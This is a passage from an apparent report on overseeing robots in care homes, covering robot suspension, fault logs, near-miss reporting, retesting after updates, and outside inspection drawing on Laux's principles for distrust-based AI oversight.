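The objection to suspending the robot is much stronger for lifting. Suspension may leave a resident in a wet bed until a second carer arrives, or tempt the lone carer to lift her by hand. It is still right if one carer cannot get a resident down from a stalled robot, but the home has to arrange for somebody to come in, and it has to record how long residents wait. If the home has to suspend the robot every week, it has too few night staff, and the shortage went unnoticed while the robot was doing the lifting.

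### Logs, near misses and software updates

Drills are occasional, so a home also needs a record of what happens between them. The robot's log should show when each fault began, when the robot raised an alert, when somebody overrode it and which software version it was running. If the robot's clock matches the call system's, the home can compare the log with the rota and see who was free.

Eide and Holt propose raw logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. People would record their conclusions separately and could revise them. This would matter after an injury, when the robot's maker and the home both have a reason to prefer a different version of events.

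A robot can log only what it detects. The delivery robot with the drifting sensor might graze a chair leg and record an uneventful trip. Staff therefore need a quick way to report near misses, such as a robot that stopped late or an alarm that nobody answered. Nobody seems to have published figures on how often near misses happen with robots in care homes. A home should interpret its own figures carefully, because a rise in reports may mean that the robot is getting worse or that staff have become more willing to report.

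Staff may suspect that managers will use these records against them. *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings* (Boudouraki, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in Britain with four older people and four professionals who had done research in care homes. The professionals opposed collecting data on staff stress because they expected managers to use any data about workers to cut costs. The group was tiny, but a home that wants honest reports should agree with its staff beforehand that it will use the records to investigate robots and rotas, not to discipline anyone for a slow response. The professionals also said that care homes generally have no IT specialist, so the maker should supply logs that a manager can read.

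A software update can make earlier drill results out of date. Langer and colleagues say it is unsettled how often to repeat tests, and whether an update or a change of staff should trigger one. It seems sensible for a care home to retest after any update that affects how the robot moves, senses or lifts, and after much of the night team has changed. The workshop's professionals said staff turnover is high, so staff changes may prompt retests more often than updates do.

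Eide and Holt add the useful rule that a retest must include every confirmed failure that led to it. A home could keep a list of every mistake its robot has made and test for each one before letting an updated robot near residents. Eide and Holt would also require a reassessment when the surroundings change too much, even if the robot has not. At the Barcelona home, where small changes to the furniture could disrupt Temi's navigation, rearranging the dining room would have been enough to require a reassessment. Homes should install updates on a weekday morning, when plenty of people are around to notice a problem.

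### Who should check from outside

Care homes sometimes misjudge their own staffing. The London Fire Brigade's *report on auditing of care homes* found poor emergency planning, or possibly too few staff to carry out the plan, in 14% of the 177 homes inspected. Some managers had underestimated how many staff they would need at night. Compulsory drills are not always done properly either. In the United States, fire drills are regularly among the most common failings in safety inspections, according to AHCA/NCAL's *Conducting Effective and Compliant Fire Drills*.

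Johann Laux of the University of Oxford has proposed building distrust into the oversight of AI. The idea comes from democratic theory, in which people have good reason to trust a government because elections and independent courts guard against officials who fail or cheat. Laux distinguishes overseers who can change a decision as the system makes it, such as a carer beside a robot, from those who review it afterwards, such as an inspector. Either may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, so the proposal sets out six principles:

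- **Justification:** an institution gives evidence that its overseers can do the job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, in case one has bad motives or poor judgement.
- **Limited powers:** no overseeing body controls everything, and each can check another.
- **Accountability:** people whom a decision harms can complain, appeal or go to court.
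- **Transparency:** the public can see how the oversight works and how well it performs in tests.

Laux expects these principles to improve incentives more reliably than they improve competence. Rotation, for example, may replace an auditor who knows the robot well with one who does not. The proposal is mainly for public institutions, and a home with 40 residents cannot set up panels and appeal bodies of its own. Justification and transparency are much easier to adopt, since a home that runs drills already has evidence and only needs to publish it.

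Ontario's fire drills show how an outside check could work. The local fire chief approves the scenario, and a directive from the provincial fire marshal sets out how to develop and observe the drill, according to the Municipality of Greenstone's *vulnerable occupancy* page. The care inspectorate would be the natural observer for robot drills because it can already act on unsafe staffing. The maker should help to stage the fault safely but should not judge the result, since a good result would help it sell robots.

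Until inspectors start observing drills, neighbouring homes could observe each other's. The visiting manager should choose the shift, because a home that chooses its own will probably avoid nights when only one carer is on duty.
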